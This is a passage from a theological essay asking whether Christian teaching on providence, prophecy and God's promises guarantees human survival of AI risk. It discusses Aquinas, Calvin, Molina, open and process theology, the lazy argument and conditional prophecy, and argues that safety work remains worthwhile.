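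But the former Catholic was too sure that extinction contradicts basic dogma. The creeds state that Christ will return, but it is an inference that he will find people alive. The inference is a good one if Paul is a reliable guide, but Wygnański could have challenged it. Early in his essay, Wygnański also suggests that God's promise to Abraham of descendants as numerous as the stars might be literally true, now that astronomers know of at least two trillion galaxies. This creates a difficulty for him, because a literal and unconditional promise would rule out extinction for a very long time. He seems to treat its fulfilment as something God wants and humans could prevent, because he ends by saying that the future is "at least partly, in humanity's hands".

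In a later article, *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (2024), Wygnański wrote that the power to cause extinction raises "new and thorny questions" about providence and eschatology, but he set them aside to ask how Christian hope could motivate people to protect distant generations.

### Could self-destruction bring Christ back?

The two sides could be reconciled if human self-destruction itself brought on the parousia. Christ would return just before the last people died, so there would still be somebody alive for him to judge. In his 2022 essay, Wygnański sees no grounds for presuming this, and he rejects the idea of the end as "history's safety net in case of man-made calamity". He draws on the theologian Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who argue that the timing of Christ's return depends partly on how people respond to God.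 Wygnański takes this to mean that it depends on humanity succeeding.

Some Christians expect such a rescue. Mike Bennett, an editor for the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, reads Matthew 24:22 as a prophecy that humanity will come to the brink of extinction and that Christ will return to prevent it. His article *Will Humans Go Extinct?*, for Life, Hope & Truth, mentions AI among the dangers, along with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He sees praying for Christ's return as Christians' part in the rescue.

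If a near-extinction reliably brought Christ back, a reckless AI company could in effect choose the date, although Jesus says that only the Father knows it. Bennett could answer that God foresaw the crisis and set the date with it in mind, so nobody would be forcing God to act. That answer is coherent, but it means that until the last moment nobody could tell by looking at the world whether it was heading for rescue or extinction.

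Someone who believes in such a rescue therefore has no reason to be calmer about AI. They must reject Evan Hubinger's estimate for the death of every person, but could accept the same figure for a disaster that kills nearly everyone before Christ intervenes. Bennett expects suffering worse than anything in history before the rescue.

### Which AI outcomes would the guarantee exclude?

If the argument from the creeds is sound, Christ will find people alive when he returns, so AI could not kill every human being before then, whether through a deliberate attack, an engineered disease or the side effects of its other activities. This guarantee would not delay his return, however, and if he returned this evening, it would have lasted only until then.

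A promise that humanity will survive would still allow an AI-designed plague that left very few survivors. The New Testament counts eight people on Noah's ark, and the promise would hold if only eight survived again. If Matthew 16:18 means that the church on earth will last, at least some of the survivors would have to be Christians. A believer would need a further doctrine to argue that more people must survive, such as the belief that God has fixed how many people he will save and will not end history before they have all been born.

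The guarantee would also be compatible with humans permanently losing control to machines, provided the machines kept some of us alive. In Genesis 1:28, God tells human beings to rule over the other creatures, but people can lose what God has told them to look after. In Revelation 13, a beast rules every nation for forty-two months. Christians expect Christ's return to end every such regime, so on their view no machine could rule forever. But they don't know when he will return, and a takeover that lasted ten thousand years would be permanent for everyone who lived under it. Matthew 16:18 might add the restriction that the machines could oppress the church but never destroy it.

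The guarantee is hardest to apply to machine successors. It would rule out machines killing everyone, even if they carried on a flourishing civilisation, because every human being would still be dead. A gradual change is less clear-cut. Riedener leaves replacement by another intelligence out of his main argument, but at the end he imagines humans turning into a non-human AI and leaving mankind behind. He asks whether we would then have missed our natural purpose by failing to preserve the species, or fulfilled it by perfecting our ingenuity. Believers in the guarantee face a similar problem. If our descendants replaced their brains with machinery piece by piece over several centuries, believers would need to know when those descendants stopped being human to tell whether God had promised to prevent it. The creeds mention only the living and the dead, and Paul seems to have had in mind people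 much like his readers.

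## Could a God who governs history let humanity destroy itself?

We can rely on a promise that humanity will survive only if God has the power to keep it, and Christians disagree about how God controls what people do. Suppose the director of an AI laboratory has a system that will kill everyone if it gets out. Her safety team has warned her, and a rival is a few weeks behind. Nobody is forcing her to release the system, but she decides to. Christian thinkers have at least five accounts of what God would be doing while she decided.

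If a person's choice would lead to many deaths, God could in principle prevent them in three ways. He could keep her from ever facing the choice, influence what she chooses, or let her choose and then control what follows. Nemesius, a bishop in Syria in the late fourth century, allowed for the third. Fergusson reports that Nemesius thought some actions are genuinely up to us, while God controls their consequences, either through the order of nature or through a special act that may answer our prayers.

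God could stop a person's plan from causing extinction without taking away that person's freedom to choose, though people often say otherwise. Suppose the director of an AI lab chooses to release a dangerous system, and a fault destroys it a minute later. She chose just as freely as she would have if the system had kept running. God's reason for letting evil plans succeed must therefore be more than respect for the choice itself.

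### Aquinas and permission

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied the distinction between primary and secondary causes to human choices as well as natural events. *Not a Sparrow Falls*, an essay on providence, quotes him as seeing no objection to "one and the same action issuing from a primary and secondary agent". On this view, the release would be wholly the director's act and would also depend wholly on God.

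This seems to make God responsible for the release. Aquinas answers with the example of a man who limps. The man's power of movement produces the walking, but the limp comes from his crooked leg. In the same way, God gives the director the power to act, but the fault in her action comes from her. On this account, God wills to permit the evil but does not will the evil itself.

Aquinas's theory of causes does not rule out God permitting an act that kills everyone. Aquinas says that God lets particular things go wrong for the good of the whole universe, which includes much besides human beings. Lions, for example, could not live if no animals died. He believed that history would continue until the number of people God meant to save was complete, so he would have expected God to prevent human extinction before then. But that belief came from Christian teaching about God's purposes and doesn't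 follow from his theory of causes.

If God has promised that humanity will survive, Aquinas's view implies that God can keep the promise by moving an AI lab director's will from within. Another person could only threaten her or argue with her, but God made her will and sustains it, so he can incline her to keep her lab's system locked up without forcing her. Many philosophers doubt that a choice is free if God infallibly brings it about, and Catholic theologians argued bitterly over this in the late sixteenth century.

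### A God who ordains everything

Calvin rejected the idea that God merely permits evil. The Westminster Confession, which mostly English clergy wrote in the 1640s, states that God ordained "whatsoever comes to pass", though it adds that he is not the author of sin and does no violence to anyone's will. On this view, if the director releases the system, God decided from all eternity that she would. She is still free in the sense that she does what she wants without being coerced. Fergusson finds a similar view in Augustine, for whom human freedom lies "within rather than outside divine providence".

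The favourite biblical example is Joseph, whose brothers sold him into slavery. Years later he told them that they had meant it for evil and God had meant it for good. A Calvinist could say the same of the director, though the good would be much harder to identify if nobody were left alive to benefit.

If God ordains everything, humanity will die out early if and only if he has decreed it, and nobody can work out the decree in advance. God would be equally in control whether or not people survived, so his control, in which believers often take comfort, doesn't guarantee survival. A promise from God that humanity would not die out early would settle the matter, and he could easily keep it by ordaining that an AI lab's director decide, for her own reasons, not to release a dangerous system.

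The evangelical theologian H. Dermot McDonald worried about the opposite error, complaining that people invoke secondary causes and human autonomy until God has "singularly little to do". Someone who shares this worry can't defend God by saying that an AI laboratory caused human extinction while God stood by.

### Choosing a world

The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina wanted to keep God's detailed control of history together with a stronger kind of freedom, on which the director could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances. In a book of 1588 he put God's knowledge in a logical order:

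1. God knows everything that could happen.
2. God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation. Molina called this middle knowledge.
3. God chooses which creatures and situations to create, and so knows everything that will happen.

God does not decide what he knows at the second step. If it is true that the director would release the system with a rival close behind her, God cannot make it false, but he can slow the rival down. Molinists like to cite 1 Samuel 23, in which David asks God whether the people of Keilah would hand him over to King Saul. God says they would, so David leaves and is never handed over.

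Extinction is possible on this view too, because God could have chosen a world that contains it, knowing what the director would do. If he had promised survival, he would have chosen a world in which humanity survives. The director may be someone who would release the system under any conditions, so God might be unable to make a world in which she runs the laboratory and freely holds back. But he could give her job to someone else. He would be unable to keep a promise of survival only if humanity destroyed itself in every world he could make, including those in which he broke every fatal machine.

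The usual objection is to the second step. If the director never faces the choice, it is hard to see what makes it true that she would have released the system, since neither she nor God decided that she would. Critics conclude that there is no such truth, and that God therefore could not have used it to plan history.

### An unsettled future

Open theists accept that criticism and also deny that God has complete knowledge of what free creatures will do. Clark Pinnock and four colleagues argued for this position in *The Openness of God* (1994), the book that gave the movement its name. On the usual version of the view, God still knows everything there is to know, because a free choice does not exist until somebody makes it. Before the director decides, God knows that she might or might not release the system, and he probably knows the odds better than anyone else.

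Extinction is therefore a more alarming possibility than on the older accounts, because it could happen without God planning it or knowing for certain that it was coming. But an open theist's God can still make promises. People often compare him to a chess master who can't foresee a novice's every move but can be sure of winning. He could warn the director, and if she ignored him he could disable the system or keep a few people alive. He could promise that humanity will survive because the promise would be about his own actions, which he can decide in advance.

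This depends on God being willing to intervene. *A problem in the theology of providence*, an essay on a website about evolution and suffering, describes Philip Clayton and Steven Knapp's argument that we should not expect him to. They argue that if God had prevented even one disaster, such as the tsunami of December 2004, he would have taken on a duty to intervene every time his creatures were in danger. They call this principle "Not Even Once". It would rule out God causing a hardware fault in the director's laboratory to prevent human extinction.

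The principle seems too strict. If God had promised that the species would survive, he would have a reason to prevent its extinction that he did not have in other cases, although this would be little comfort to the victims in those cases. The same essay asks whether God would have saved our ancestors when their numbers fell dangerously low about 70,000 years ago, and whether he would let us exterminate ourselves now. It treats both questions as unanswerable. Humanity's survival then is weak evidence about what God would do now, because if our ancestors had died out, nobody would be here to ask.

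### Persuasion only

Process theologians follow the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought of the world as made up of events rather than lasting things. In their view, God offers creatures the best possibility open to them at every moment, which they can accept or reject. He works by attraction and cannot compel anything. Open theists, by contrast, usually say that God could control people but chooses not to for the sake of love or freedom.

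God might work through the director's conscience, a colleague's argument or a sudden dislike of her own ambition, but he can't cut the power if she goes ahead. Clayton and Knapp take a similar position, allowing God to influence minds but not to interfere with physical events. This distinction is awkward because brains are physical too, as the essay describing their argument points out.

This is the only account on which God could not guarantee survival even if he wanted to. Suppose his persuasion works on ninety-nine out of every hundred people in the director's position, and each decision is independent. After a hundred such decisions, the chance that nobody has released a fatal system is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. After five hundred, it is below one per cent. People could improve those odds by building fewer dangerous systems. God could promise to keep encouraging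 them to do so, but not that they would listen.

### Kaufman's challenge

The Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman thought nuclear weapons had made the traditional accounts obsolete. He argued this in his 1982 presidential address to the American Academy of Religion, published as "Nuclear Eschatology and the Study of Religion" in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* (1983). He developed the ideas in lectures at the University of Manchester, which became *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985).

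Like Günther Anders, Kaufman contrasted the end that Christians had looked forward to, God's final triumph over evil, with a nuclear war that would complete nothing. James (2025), in *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On*, compares such an end with one person's suicide, after which the things that person valued still exist and other people can learn from the death or respond to it with compassion. If humanity killed itself, nobody would be left to do either.

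Kaufman concluded from this that people should give up the idea of a God who steers history to a certain goal. He also thought the idea was dangerous, since people who expect God to prevent the worst will not take full responsibility for preventing it themselves. He thought they could hope that history would open up a way through, but should not rely on it "with easy confidence" (1985 book, quoted in Floyd, 2019, *Critical and Comparative Analysis of Jürgen Moltmann's and Gordon Kaufman's Environmental Theologies*).

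Kaufman instead identified God with the evolutionary process that produced life and human beings. Devotion to God now meant taking responsibility for the continuation of life on earth. Human extinction would be a disaster for God too, though Kaufman called it a setback, which perhaps left room for other creatures to try again. In his later work he preferred to call God "creativity", which would keep producing new things of value after we were gone but could not intervene to save us.

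### Does the bomb refute providence?

Kaufman's claim that the old picture is false goes beyond his evidence. The existence of a weapon that could kill everyone does not show that God would let anyone use it that way. On all five accounts the director has her fatal system, but on four of them God could still make sure it never killed everyone.

This may not have troubled Kaufman much. Floyd explains that Kaufman believed God is beyond human knowledge and that theologians construct ideas of God to help people live, so he judged those ideas largely by their effects. On this view, if belief in a sovereign God makes people careless with bombs, that is a reason to replace it, even if no one can show that it is untrue. But most believers want to know whether God really governs history, and a belief can be true even if it makes some people careless.

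Some people did show the carelessness that Kaufman feared. In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, John Austin Baker (1983), the Bishop of Salisbury, described letters he had received from people who were sure that God was in control. Some expected a miracle to prevent nuclear war. Others thought that if war came it would be God's will, and still others that God would protect the country if it disarmed. Baker remarked that none of them needed to lose sleep, whatever anyone decided. Letters to one bishop can't show how common these attitudes were.

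Baker proposed a less drastic remedy than Kaufman's. He argued that God cares for the world partly through the decisions of his human servants, who must therefore work out for themselves what is right and wise. If they do their best, he wrote, the result will help advance God's kingdom. It is hard to see how this could be true if they did their best and everyone died, unless the kingdom lies beyond death. Baker seems to have meant something like this, because he also said that belief in resurrection, judgement and eternal life covers any fate we could bring on ourselves.

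Richard Bauckham, who taught at Manchester, heard Kaufman's lectures and talked with him about them. He credits those conversations in his discussion of providence in *Theology after Hiroshima* (Bauckham, 1985). Bauckham found remarkably few theologians who had written about Hiroshima. He agreed with Kaufman that it had revealed something new, but he did not think it required a new God.

Bauckham's *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust* argues that God is committed to human survival, but that people cannot presume he will prevent a nuclear war. Bauckham too reads the pledge to Noah as covering only God's own acts. In the same chapter, Genesis gives people the task of restraining human violence, but Bauckham sees "no guarantee that it will work for ever". God might judge us by leaving us to the consequences of our sin. Those who work for peace can be confident that God is on their side,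 though not that they will succeed.

Bauckham's reply is the best of these because it removes the complacency that worried Kaufman and keeps a God who can act. Its weak point is the word "committed", since a father committed to his child's survival would need a very good reason to stand by while the child drank poison. Bauckham's distinction between what God does and what he lets people do also fits some accounts of providence better than others. If God ordains every event, the director's release of the system is part of his plan, and the Bible does describe destruction carried out by humans as God's work. In Isaiah 10, for example, God calls the invading Assyrians "the rod of my anger". A Calvinist might therefore have a better case than other Christians for reading the pledge to Noah as protection against self-destruction, although the pledge's references to the Flood would still limit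 its scope.

James, a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book on Kaufman, wonders whether Kaufman needed to treat human and divine power as though one could grow only if the other shrank. He cites the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who argues that God's action gives creatures their power to act. Aquinas would have agreed. Tanner's argument is a good answer to the claim that nuclear weapons have reduced God's sovereignty, but it is not reassuring, since God would then also be giving the director the power to release her system.

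James also doubts that fear makes people more responsible. He thinks that calm is better than "a pins-and-needles sense of urgency" in any calamity, and that confidence in the final triumph of good is better than fighting off a destruction that is bound to come. Floyd raises a related problem for Kaufman's alternative. If nobody is going to redeem us, and nearly every species that ever lived has died out, some people may decide to enjoy themselves while they can. Both objections, like Kaufman's charge that the old belief is dangerous, are claims about how people behave, which none of the three theologians could settle by argument alone.

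### What a promise would add

None of the five accounts rules out extinction on its own. Aquinas's God could permit it, Calvin's could ordain it, and Molina's could choose a world that contains it. An open theist's God could let it happen, and a process theologian's could fail to persuade us against it. If God has also promised that humanity will survive until the end, the first four accounts rule out an earlier extinction, and in all four he could keep that promise without forcing the director's choice. In process theology God could not guarantee such a promise, because he can only persuade.

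A Christian who argues that AI cannot kill everyone because God is sovereign has left out a step. Sovereignty would explain how God could keep a promise that humanity will survive, but the Christian also needs a reason, from Scripture or the creeds, to think God made that promise.

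## If the future is in God's hands, is prevention pointless?

Suppose God has promised that humanity will survive until the end. Working to prevent extinction then looks like a waste of effort, since it was never going to happen. Ancient critics of the Stoics used the same reasoning against the belief that fate determines everything. Philosophers call it the idle argument, or the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. The usual example is a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor:

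1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Hardly anyone gives up on doctors after hearing this, but it takes some care to say which step is wrong.

### Fated together

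Cicero, in *de Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC), reports how Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, answered the argument that effort is pointless if the future is fated. Chrysippus said that fate settles some events together. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it is absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Fate may likewise have settled both that a patient will recover and that he will call the doctor who cures him. It is then a mistake to say that he will recover whether or not he calls the doctor, because an outcome can be certain and still depend on its causes.

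Christians adopted this answer early. The pagan critic Celsus had argued that if Jesus was God and predicted Judas's betrayal, the betrayal had to happen, so Jesus was to blame for it. In his third-century reply, *Contra Celsum*, Origen argued that a prediction does not cause the event and that Judas could have acted otherwise. He also parodied the idle argument by reasoning that if it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman, so there is no point in sleeping with one.

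The doctor is a less clear case than the wrestler or the parent, because patients sometimes recover without one. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant that fate includes whatever causes actually bring about the recovery. Similarly, a believer could say that God will save humanity through AI safety research, but God might equally use a hardware fault or a treaty that governments signed for other reasons. Chrysippus's answer rebuts an argument for doing nothing but leaves open whether any particular effort is needed.

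In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, Calvin responds to people who gave the idle argument a Christian form. They held that if God has fixed the moment of our death, it is useless to send for physicians or avoid roads with robbers on them. Calvin replies that the God who fixed the limits of our life also entrusted us with its care. He says a danger may turn out not to be fatal because God gave us a remedy and we used it. He adds that God hides the future from us so that we will treat dangers as uncertain and keep resisting them.

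That last point is hard to apply to the survival guarantee. If God has promised that humanity will survive, he has already revealed how this danger ends, so Calvin's advice would need to work for people who know the outcome.

### The sailors and the lifeboat

Paul is in that position in *Acts 27*. He is a prisoner on a ship to Rome, and a storm has driven it across the sea for so long that everyone has given up hope. An angel tells him that God has granted him the lives of all who sail with him, and Paul tells the others that the ship will be lost but nobody will die. On the fourteenth night the sailors sense land and lower the lifeboat to escape, pretending they are going to lay out anchors. Paul tells the centurion and his soldiers, "Unless these men stay with the ship, you cannot be saved," and the soldiers cut the lifeboat loose. Paul then urges everyone to eat because they need food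 to survive, and also repeats that none of them will lose a hair. All 276 people reach the shore, some on planks.

In his commentary on Acts 27:21-32, Calvin finds it strange that Paul should talk as if a few sailors could cancel God's promise. He answers that when God tells believers about his power, he does not mean to encourage "sluggishness and carelessness". Calvin gives the example of King Hezekiah, who had God's promise that Jerusalem would not fall to the Assyrians. If Hezekiah had then opened the gates, Calvin says, Isaiah would have cried out that he was destroying himself and the city. Calvin also insists that God is not bound to any particular means.

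The promise and the warning are consistent as long as the angel promised only that everyone would survive. It could be true both that the passengers would drown if the sailors left and that the sailors would not leave. The promise and the warning would conflict if the angel had promised that everyone would survive no matter what the crew did. Much of the confusion about providence and prevention comes from treating these two promises as the same.

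It was obvious to Paul that a ship in a storm needs its sailors, but with AI, nobody can be nearly as sure which laboratory, law or line of research humanity can't do without.

Thomas Aquinas considered a similar puzzle, whether prayer is useless if God has already settled everything and never changes his mind. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is becoming to pray?*, he answers that providence settles which effects will happen and also "from what causes and in what order", human acts included. He says we pray to obtain what God has decided to give in answer to prayer, and that the same holds for other human actions. In a passage that Christianity Today reprints, he applies this even to salvation. He says those whom God has predestined must still strive after good works, because that is how their predestination comes about.

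### Putting God to the test

The Bible also forbids some ways of relying on God. In Matthew 4 the devil takes Jesus to the top of the Temple and dares him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will hold up whoever trusts in him. Jesus doesn't dispute the promise but replies with Deuteronomy 6:16, which forbids putting God to the test.

Aquinas explains what counts as testing God in *Whether the temptation of God consists in certain deeds* ("temptation" here means testing). A man who gallops his horse to escape an enemy is not testing the horse, but if he gallops it for no useful purpose, he can only be trying out its speed. Likewise, people test God when they choose an avoidable danger without good reason, to see whether he will save them. Aquinas cites Augustine's remark that Paul fled his enemies because he had the means to flee, and staying would have tested God. Someone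 with no means of escape left, however, may rely on God alone.

On Aquinas's account, an AI developer who skipped an available safety check because she believed God would never let the worst happen would be testing God, even if she were right. The ban on testing God doesn't cover every risk. A developer who took a risk in the hope of curing diseases would have a useful purpose, and Aquinas would have to ask whether she had taken enough care.

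### Checking the brakes

Riedener applies this kind of caution to human extinction. He argues that Christians believe God governs the roads too, yet they still stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Faith may comfort them with the thought that whatever happens has its place in a larger order, but it does not make accidents less likely or excuse anyone from taking care. Riedener sees no reason to treat extinction differently.

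An obvious reply is that extinction is different, because humanity matters to God in a way that one car journey does not. Riedener considers the suggestion that Christ's redemption of humanity would have been futile if God let humanity die out two thousand years later. He answers that God's ways are mysterious, and that if all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, extinction must at least be possible.

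This answer works well against people who reason from God's goodness alone. Before the Black Death, they would probably have said that a good God would never allow such a plague, and they would have been wrong. The answer works less well against someone who relies on a promise. God never promised that there would be no plagues, so the plagues are not evidence that he breaks his promises. The comparison with driving doesn't settle the matter either, because no angel has told a driver that she will arrive. But a driver who had been told this would still be wise to check her brakes, for the same reason that Paul kept the sailors on board.

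### How much control to give up

The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks that Christians should try somewhat less to control outcomes. In *Control or surrender*, he contrasts effective altruism, which urges people to use every chance to do good, with the Bible's praise of letting go. God tells Gideon to fight with 300 men when 32,000 are available. Jesus holds up as examples the lilies, which do nothing, and a farmer whose seed grows while he sleeps, "though he does not know how".

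Roser suggests three reasons for this, which he calls speculative. God understands the world far better than we do. People who feel responsible for everything wear themselves out. And giving up some control teaches trust and humility, as it did for Gideon, whose small army left him no room to boast. Roser thinks real trust in God must affect what Christians do, so they can't solve the problem by acting like effective altruists while feeling like trusting children. But he thinks most people who don't plan their good deeds are thoughtless rather than trusting, so more planning would usually be an improvement.

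Riedener wonders whether this means Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists. If so, he finds the view "unstable". He thinks God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it completely, and he can't see why it would justify only a certain amount of trust. He is not sure Roser meant anything so strong, and he thinks such limited trust would probably still leave Christians with good reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

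Riedener is right about brakes, but people can limit their trust without limiting it arbitrarily. Gideon gave up most of his army because God told him to, and he still attacked. The farmer sows before he sleeps. An AI safety researcher could follow their example by going home at a reasonable hour and refusing to lie for the cause, while testing each system as thoroughly as an atheist would. Tyler Wigg-Stevenson, an Anglican pastor who campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, seems to work in this spirit. In *Is It Our Job to Save the World?*, he writes that Christians should act "to serve and love" rather than to fix the world.

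### Work that might make no difference

All this shows that a believer in the guarantee may work to prevent extinction, but not that the work is a good use of her time given what else she could do. Chrysippus's patient only has to decide whether to treat one illness, but a donor has to choose among many causes.

The atheist writer Ozy Brennan presses this point in *Christians and effective altruism*, an essay on *All the Lives You Can Change* by Roser, David Zhang and J.D. Bauman. The three argue that God may save humanity through people's actions, as he used Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery, so a Christian might reasonably feel called to prevent an extinction that she trusts will never happen. Brennan asks what would have happened if the Christian had not acted. If God is definitely not going to let humanity die out, her actions would seem to make "literally zero" difference to its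 survival.

Brennan also thinks the answer that we may be God's instruments proves too much. A doctor in a rich country usually adds little, because another doctor would have treated the same patients. If she can reply that God may have chosen her for the job, nobody has grounds for telling her to work somewhere more useful. Brennan concludes that this defence justifies work to prevent extinction but undermines effective altruism itself.

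If God guarantees humanity's survival whatever people do, prevention seems unnecessary for avoiding extinction, but it could still affect how humanity survives. Brennan suggests that God might have to bring about the collapse of civilisation because nothing else would stop an engineered plague from killing everyone. An almighty God could presumably make the virus harmless instead, so he would face this choice only if he limited how he intervenes. But the history of wars and famines gives believers little reason to expect God to choose the gentlest way to save humanity.

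In the Book of Esther, Mordecai asks the queen to risk her life by pleading with the king for the Jews. He tells her that if she keeps silent, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her father's family will perish. Mordecai is sure his people will survive even without her help, but he still gives her a reason to act.

### A sum for people who are nearly sure

Few believers can be completely certain of the guarantee, since it rests on disputed readings of Scripture. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian philosopher writing around AD 200, suggested that people in doubt about fate are safer not believing in it. As Hildebrandt explains his argument, if you wrongly deny that fate governs everything, your mistake is only one of words, because you will do what you were fated to do anyway, but if you wrongly believe that it does, you may neglect things you could have done.

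One difference with the survival guarantee is that wrongly doubting it can waste money. If extinction is impossible, the money spent on preventing it could have bought malaria nets. A believer therefore needs to know roughly how much good prevention might do, as well as which mistake is worse.

Suppose that a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point if there were no guarantee, say from ten per cent to nine. Suppose also that a believer is 90 per cent sure of a guarantee that holds whatever people do. If the guarantee is real, the measure does nothing to the risk. There is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't, and then the measure has its full effect. Her expected cut in the risk is:

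(1 − 0.9) × 1 percentage point = 0.1 percentage point

The measure has one chance in a thousand of saving everybody, and otherwise it makes no difference to whether humanity dies out. About 8 billion people are alive, so on average this is equivalent to saving 8 million of them. The result depends heavily on how sure she is.

| Confidence in the guarantee | Expected cut in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved |
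|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80 million |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 99% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 80,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If a health charity could save a life for $5,000, saving 8 million would cost $40 billion. At that price, a believer who is 90 per cent sure should prefer the safety measure if it costs less than $40 billion. At 99 per cent the limit falls to $4 billion, which is still a great deal of money for AI safety. Brennan's "literally zero" applies only in the last row.

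The inputs are guesses. Nobody can measure a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction, and it is hard to say what would justify 90 per cent confidence in a reading of Paul rather than 60. The calculation also counts only people now alive.

It probably understates the measure's value in another way too. Even if the guarantee is real, the measure could save many lives, because a safeguard that stops an AI system from killing everyone would often also stop it from killing a billion people, which the guarantee never ruled out. And if God keeps his promise through people's precautions, as he did on Paul's ship, it is a mistake to count their effect as zero.

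Riedener would object to deciding by the sum alone. He thinks Christians have a duty of due care not to cause human extinction, and that they can't make up for neglecting it by doing good elsewhere. A driver who knows her brakes are faulty must repair them, even if the money would save more lives at a hospital. The sum may help a donor choose between charities, but an AI company couldn't use it to justify releasing a dangerous system and giving the savings to the poor.

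## Can a prophecy of disaster be averted?

The angel in Acts told Paul that everyone on his ship would live. Biblical prophets more often announce disasters, and some of those disasters never happen. If God can call off a disaster that his prophet has announced, perhaps he can also withdraw a promise, including one that humanity will survive until the end.

### Two tests of a prophet

In Deuteronomy 18 Moses says that a prophet whom God has not sent must be put to death, and he tells the Israelites how to recognise one. If the prophet predicts something in God's name and it doesn't happen, "it is a word that the Lord has not spoken".

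In Jeremiah 18, God sends Jeremiah to watch a potter rework a spoiled pot into a different one, and says he can do the same with nations. If God announces that he will destroy a kingdom and its people turn from evil, he will change his mind. He will also change his mind about a kingdom he has promised to build up, if its people turn to evil.

Moses said that a prophet whose prediction fails has not spoken for God, so a prophet whose warning averts disaster looks like a fraud. When Jeremiah predicted the destruction of the Temple, a crowd demanded his execution. Some elders defended him by recalling Micah, who had predicted the ruin of Jerusalem about a century earlier. King Hezekiah had begged for God's favour after Micah's warning, and God had spared the city. The elders didn't think Micah was a false prophet, even though the ruin he predicted hadn't come.

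Jeremiah applied something like Moses's rule to prophecies of good news. In Jeremiah 28, a rival prophet, Hananiah, promises that God will break Babylon's power within two years. Jeremiah replies that the prophets before them foretold war, famine and disease, and that people will know a prophet of peace is genuine when peace comes. One reason for testing good news more strictly may be that being unprepared because of a false reassurance is worse than repenting needlessly because of a false warning.

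### Jonah and Nineveh

Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, and he mentions no condition under which it would be spared. The king nevertheless orders them to fast, give up violence and put sackcloth even on their animals. "Who knows?" he says, guessing that God may relent if they repent, and God does relent.

Jonah tells God that he ran away because he knew God was merciful and would spare Nineveh. Then he sits down outside the city to see what will happen. A column from Religion News Service suggests that Nineveh's survival might make him look like a false prophet, and that even true prophets secretly want their worst predictions to come true.

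God answers by asking whether he shouldn't care about a city of more than 120,000 people, but he doesn't say whether the prophecy was true. Some readers have pointed out that the Hebrew verb for "overthrown" can also mean "turned around", in which case Jonah's prophecy came true in a way he didn't want. Nineveh fell to the Babylonians and their allies in 612 BC, so its repentance only postponed its destruction.

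### A date that can move

Jesus made a prediction that is more awkward for Christians to explain. In Mark 9:1 he says that some of those standing with him will not die before they see the kingdom of God come with power. In Mark 13 he says that his generation will not pass away until "all these things" have happened, apparently including the coming of the Son of Man in clouds. Some scholars think he meant the fall of Jerusalem, or his own enthronement in heaven. Hays, in *Was Jesus Wrong about the End?*, finds these explanations unsatisfying and concludes that Jesus did predict his return before the end of the first century. Since that return did not happen, Jesus would be a false prophet by Moses's rule.

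Christopher Hays, a New Testament scholar, wrote *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2016) with an Anglican, a Dominican friar and two Orthodox theologians. They argue that Jesus's prediction of the end was conditional, as Jeremiah's predictions were. In their view, Jesus assumed that people would respond rightly to his message, but they did not respond well enough, so God has put off the end to give them time to repent. Casey Strine, one of the five, says a prophet is more like a parent who warns a child about crossing the road than a fortune teller.

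The Catholic theologian Simon Francis Gaine sets out their case in *The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge* (*New Blackfriars*, 2016). They begin with Jeremiah's prediction that the exile in Babylon would last seventy years. The exiles did return and rebuild the Temple, but without the full restoration they had hoped for. In Daniel 9, an angel then extends the seventy years to seventy sets of seven, or 490 years. Later Jewish writers also took such delays as part of God's mystery and kept their trust in the prophecies.

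The best Christian evidence is 2 Peter 3. The writer says that God is not slow but patient, "not wanting any to perish", and tells readers to live holy lives while "waiting for and hastening" the day of God. The Greek word for "hastening" can also mean "eagerly desiring", so this phrase may not mean that people can bring the day sooner. But the writer does give human repentance as a reason for the delay.

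Several early Christians held similar views. In the second century Justin Martyr wrote that God was holding back the end because he foreknew that some people would still repent, perhaps including some not yet born. Tertullian, writing around AD 200, complained that some Christians prayed for the end to come later when he thought they should pray for it to come sooner. Yet in another work he assured Roman officials that Christians did pray for its delay. He evidently thought such prayers were worth making, whichever outcome he preferred.

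Hays also points to the Lord's Prayer, where asking for God's kingdom to come seems to imply that its timing is flexible. This is weak evidence because, on Aquinas's account, people can rightly pray for what God has already settled.

A harder problem is that Jesus seems to have expected a poor response. The blogger Pate, reviewing the book, points out that in Mark 13 the Son of Man comes after the destruction of Jerusalem, and in Matthew 10:23 he comes while the disciples are fleeing persecution from town to town. In several parables the master returns to find some of his servants unready. If Jesus expected to return to a world like that, it is hard to see why such a world would have kept him away. Hays and his colleagues show that some biblical writers thought the date could change, but their case that Jesus's own prediction depended on widespread repentance is weaker.

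### Could the end fail to come?

The end could still be certain even if its date can move. Hays and his colleagues still expect Christ to return. Nineveh's repentance cancelled its destruction, but in Hays's proposal repentance brings Christ's return closer, and a lack of repentance only delays it.

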